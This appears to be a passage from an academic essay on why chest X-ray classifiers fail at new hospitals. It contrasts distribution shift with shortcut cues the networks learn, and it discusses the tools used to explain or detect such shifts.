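A fresh sample from the same hospital can reveal overfitting or luck, but it can't distinguish shift from construal, because both predict a stable score. The sample also has to come from the same period as the original. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on patients seen up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022.

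Testing a classifier on data from another hospital can mislead in two ways. First, the score may reflect differences in how the images were labeled. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. A likely reason is that five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Second, a shortcut may still work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in both of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and still do fairly well on the external test.

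Swapping a mark tests construal most directly, because the patient and the label stay the same. The test needs a control such as the random patches, since any edit makes an image unusual. Haynes used a related test that covers parts of the image. Networks pretrained on other chest X-rays depended less on regions outside the lungs than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and they lost less performance on new datasets. Construal predicts that networks that depend less on those regions should also lose less performance, but the pretraining may also have taught the networks more about lungs.

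Retraining with different seeds is informative when several cues in the data predict the label about equally well, as in the experiments on underspecification. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that randomness in training means one published recipe can produce a whole range of models, which is why his group audited hundreds. But if a mark is very easy to use and predicts the label perfectly, every retrained model may use it. Their performance would then drop by similar amounts, as expected from shift alone. Using simpler networks did not reduce the drop.

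Here too, adding target data does little to identify the cause. The pneumonia network trained on NIH images improved from 0.695 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai when images from there were added to its training data. But a network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there, and the NIH score fell slightly, from 0.750 to 0.733. Combining the hospitals' data mainly improved the pooled score. The Indiana score also rose, which suggests some benefit, though the margins of error there are wide. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning. If a new hospital contributes only patients with COVID-19, the marks on its images become another shortcut, so DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital supply images both with and without the disease.

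Auditing the labels helped to rule out one explanation of the COVID-19 results, a concept shift caused by differences in labelling. The images from scientific papers probably showed clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient may have a normal X-ray. When DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, performance still dropped.

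### Tools for explaining a shift

After detecting a shift, developers may want a description of what has changed. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe it with a function T that moves each case in the old data to a place in the new data. The simplest version adds the difference between the averages:

T(x) = x + (μ_new − μ_old)

Zech and colleagues' patients had an average age of 46.9 at the NIH and 63.2 at Mount Sinai. A function could match the averages by adding 16.3 years to every NIH patient's age, or by adding 32.6 years to a random half of them and leaving the rest unchanged. Because many functions can describe the same shift, Kulinski and Inouye look for one that is simple enough to understand, moves the cases as little as possible and brings the old data close to the new. The function may change only a few variables, or move each of several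 groups by its own fixed amount.

Individual pixels have no useful meaning, so for images they suggest showing people pairs of pictures from before and after the change. This can reveal an unsuspected difference, but it describes the data, not the model. A hospital could learn that its patients are older than those in the training data without learning whether its classifier uses signs of age.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares how a model uses its inputs on familiar and new cases. It uses Shapley values, which split the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each input. The method trains a second classifier to distinguish the Shapley values of new cases from those of familiar ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the original model seems to be using its inputs as before. The method doesn't flag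 changes in inputs that the model ignores. In one test, a model trained on Californian data predicted who has a long commute. Its Shapley values changed most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the change.

This method can miss failures like that of the cow and camel classifier. Pastures are equally common in both regions, and the background rule classifies every pasture the same way, so its Shapley values have the same distribution in both regions even though the rule stops working in the new one. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance without labels. They tested it on tabular data and left open whether it is useful for images.

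Chapagai and colleagues used saliency maps in a similar way, measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, the maps for five of six findings were less concentrated at Stanford than at the NIH, so the explanations had shifted. But the measure did little to identify wrong answers. Adding it to an error detector based on the network's confidence could have raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Many false alarms, like correct answers, rested on evidence inside the chest. Confidence alone was more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of the network's positive answers in Hanoi cut the share that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%.

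### Whether one explanation reduces to another

Someone who favours distribution shift as the explanation could argue that every misconstrual is a shift, because it causes errors only when the inputs change. This is nearly true of the COVID-19 networks. In their training data, an image's source always correctly predicted whether the patient had the disease, so relying on the source caused no errors until the networks were given images whose source did not predict the disease.

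The argument fails if the cue is imperfect. Zech and colleagues mention that many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. A network that detects only the tube finds those 80 and misses the 20 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. It makes these errors in the ordinary test as well as in use, even without a distribution shift.

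A misconstrual can also cause no errors. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares a COVID-19 classifier that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. People can know something from a classifier's answer only if the answer could not easily have been wrong. A defender of the reduction could reply that every misconstrual would cause errors under some possible shift. That is a much weaker claim, and working out which shift would cause errors requires knowing which cue the classifier relies on.

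Distribution shift can't be reduced to construal either. People must choose variables before they can describe a shift, and the description depends on their choices. Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on which inputs are recorded, and the rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai depended partly on what its labels counted as pneumonia. But the reversed images from the emergency department already differed from the others, and a network could tell them apart, before anyone had thought of reversal as a variable. "Construal" also covers two separate things, the designers' choice of variables and the cues a network learns.

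A shift can cause failures without any sign that a model has misread its inputs. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but almost all their scores fell below the cut-off chosen at the NIH. A good ranking doesn't prove that the network used the right evidence, but the change in scores can explain the missed cases, and a new cut-off could recover many of them even if the network kept using the same cues.

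Distribution shift and construal both fit the map metaphor. A shift resembles using a map of one region in another, and a misconstrual resembles misreading the map's symbols. But they are more than restatements of the metaphor, which would have fitted equally well if swapping the markers had changed nothing and the networks had failed for some other reason. The figure of 0.861 came from the rates of disease at two hospitals, and the importance of the markers came from an experiment; neither could have been worked out from the metaphor. The metaphor also covers mistakes that people make about the network, which shift and construal do not. A doctor who takes an AUC of 0.931 as a measure of how well the network recognizes pneumonia has confused the map with the territory, even if the network is used only at the hospitals where it was trained.
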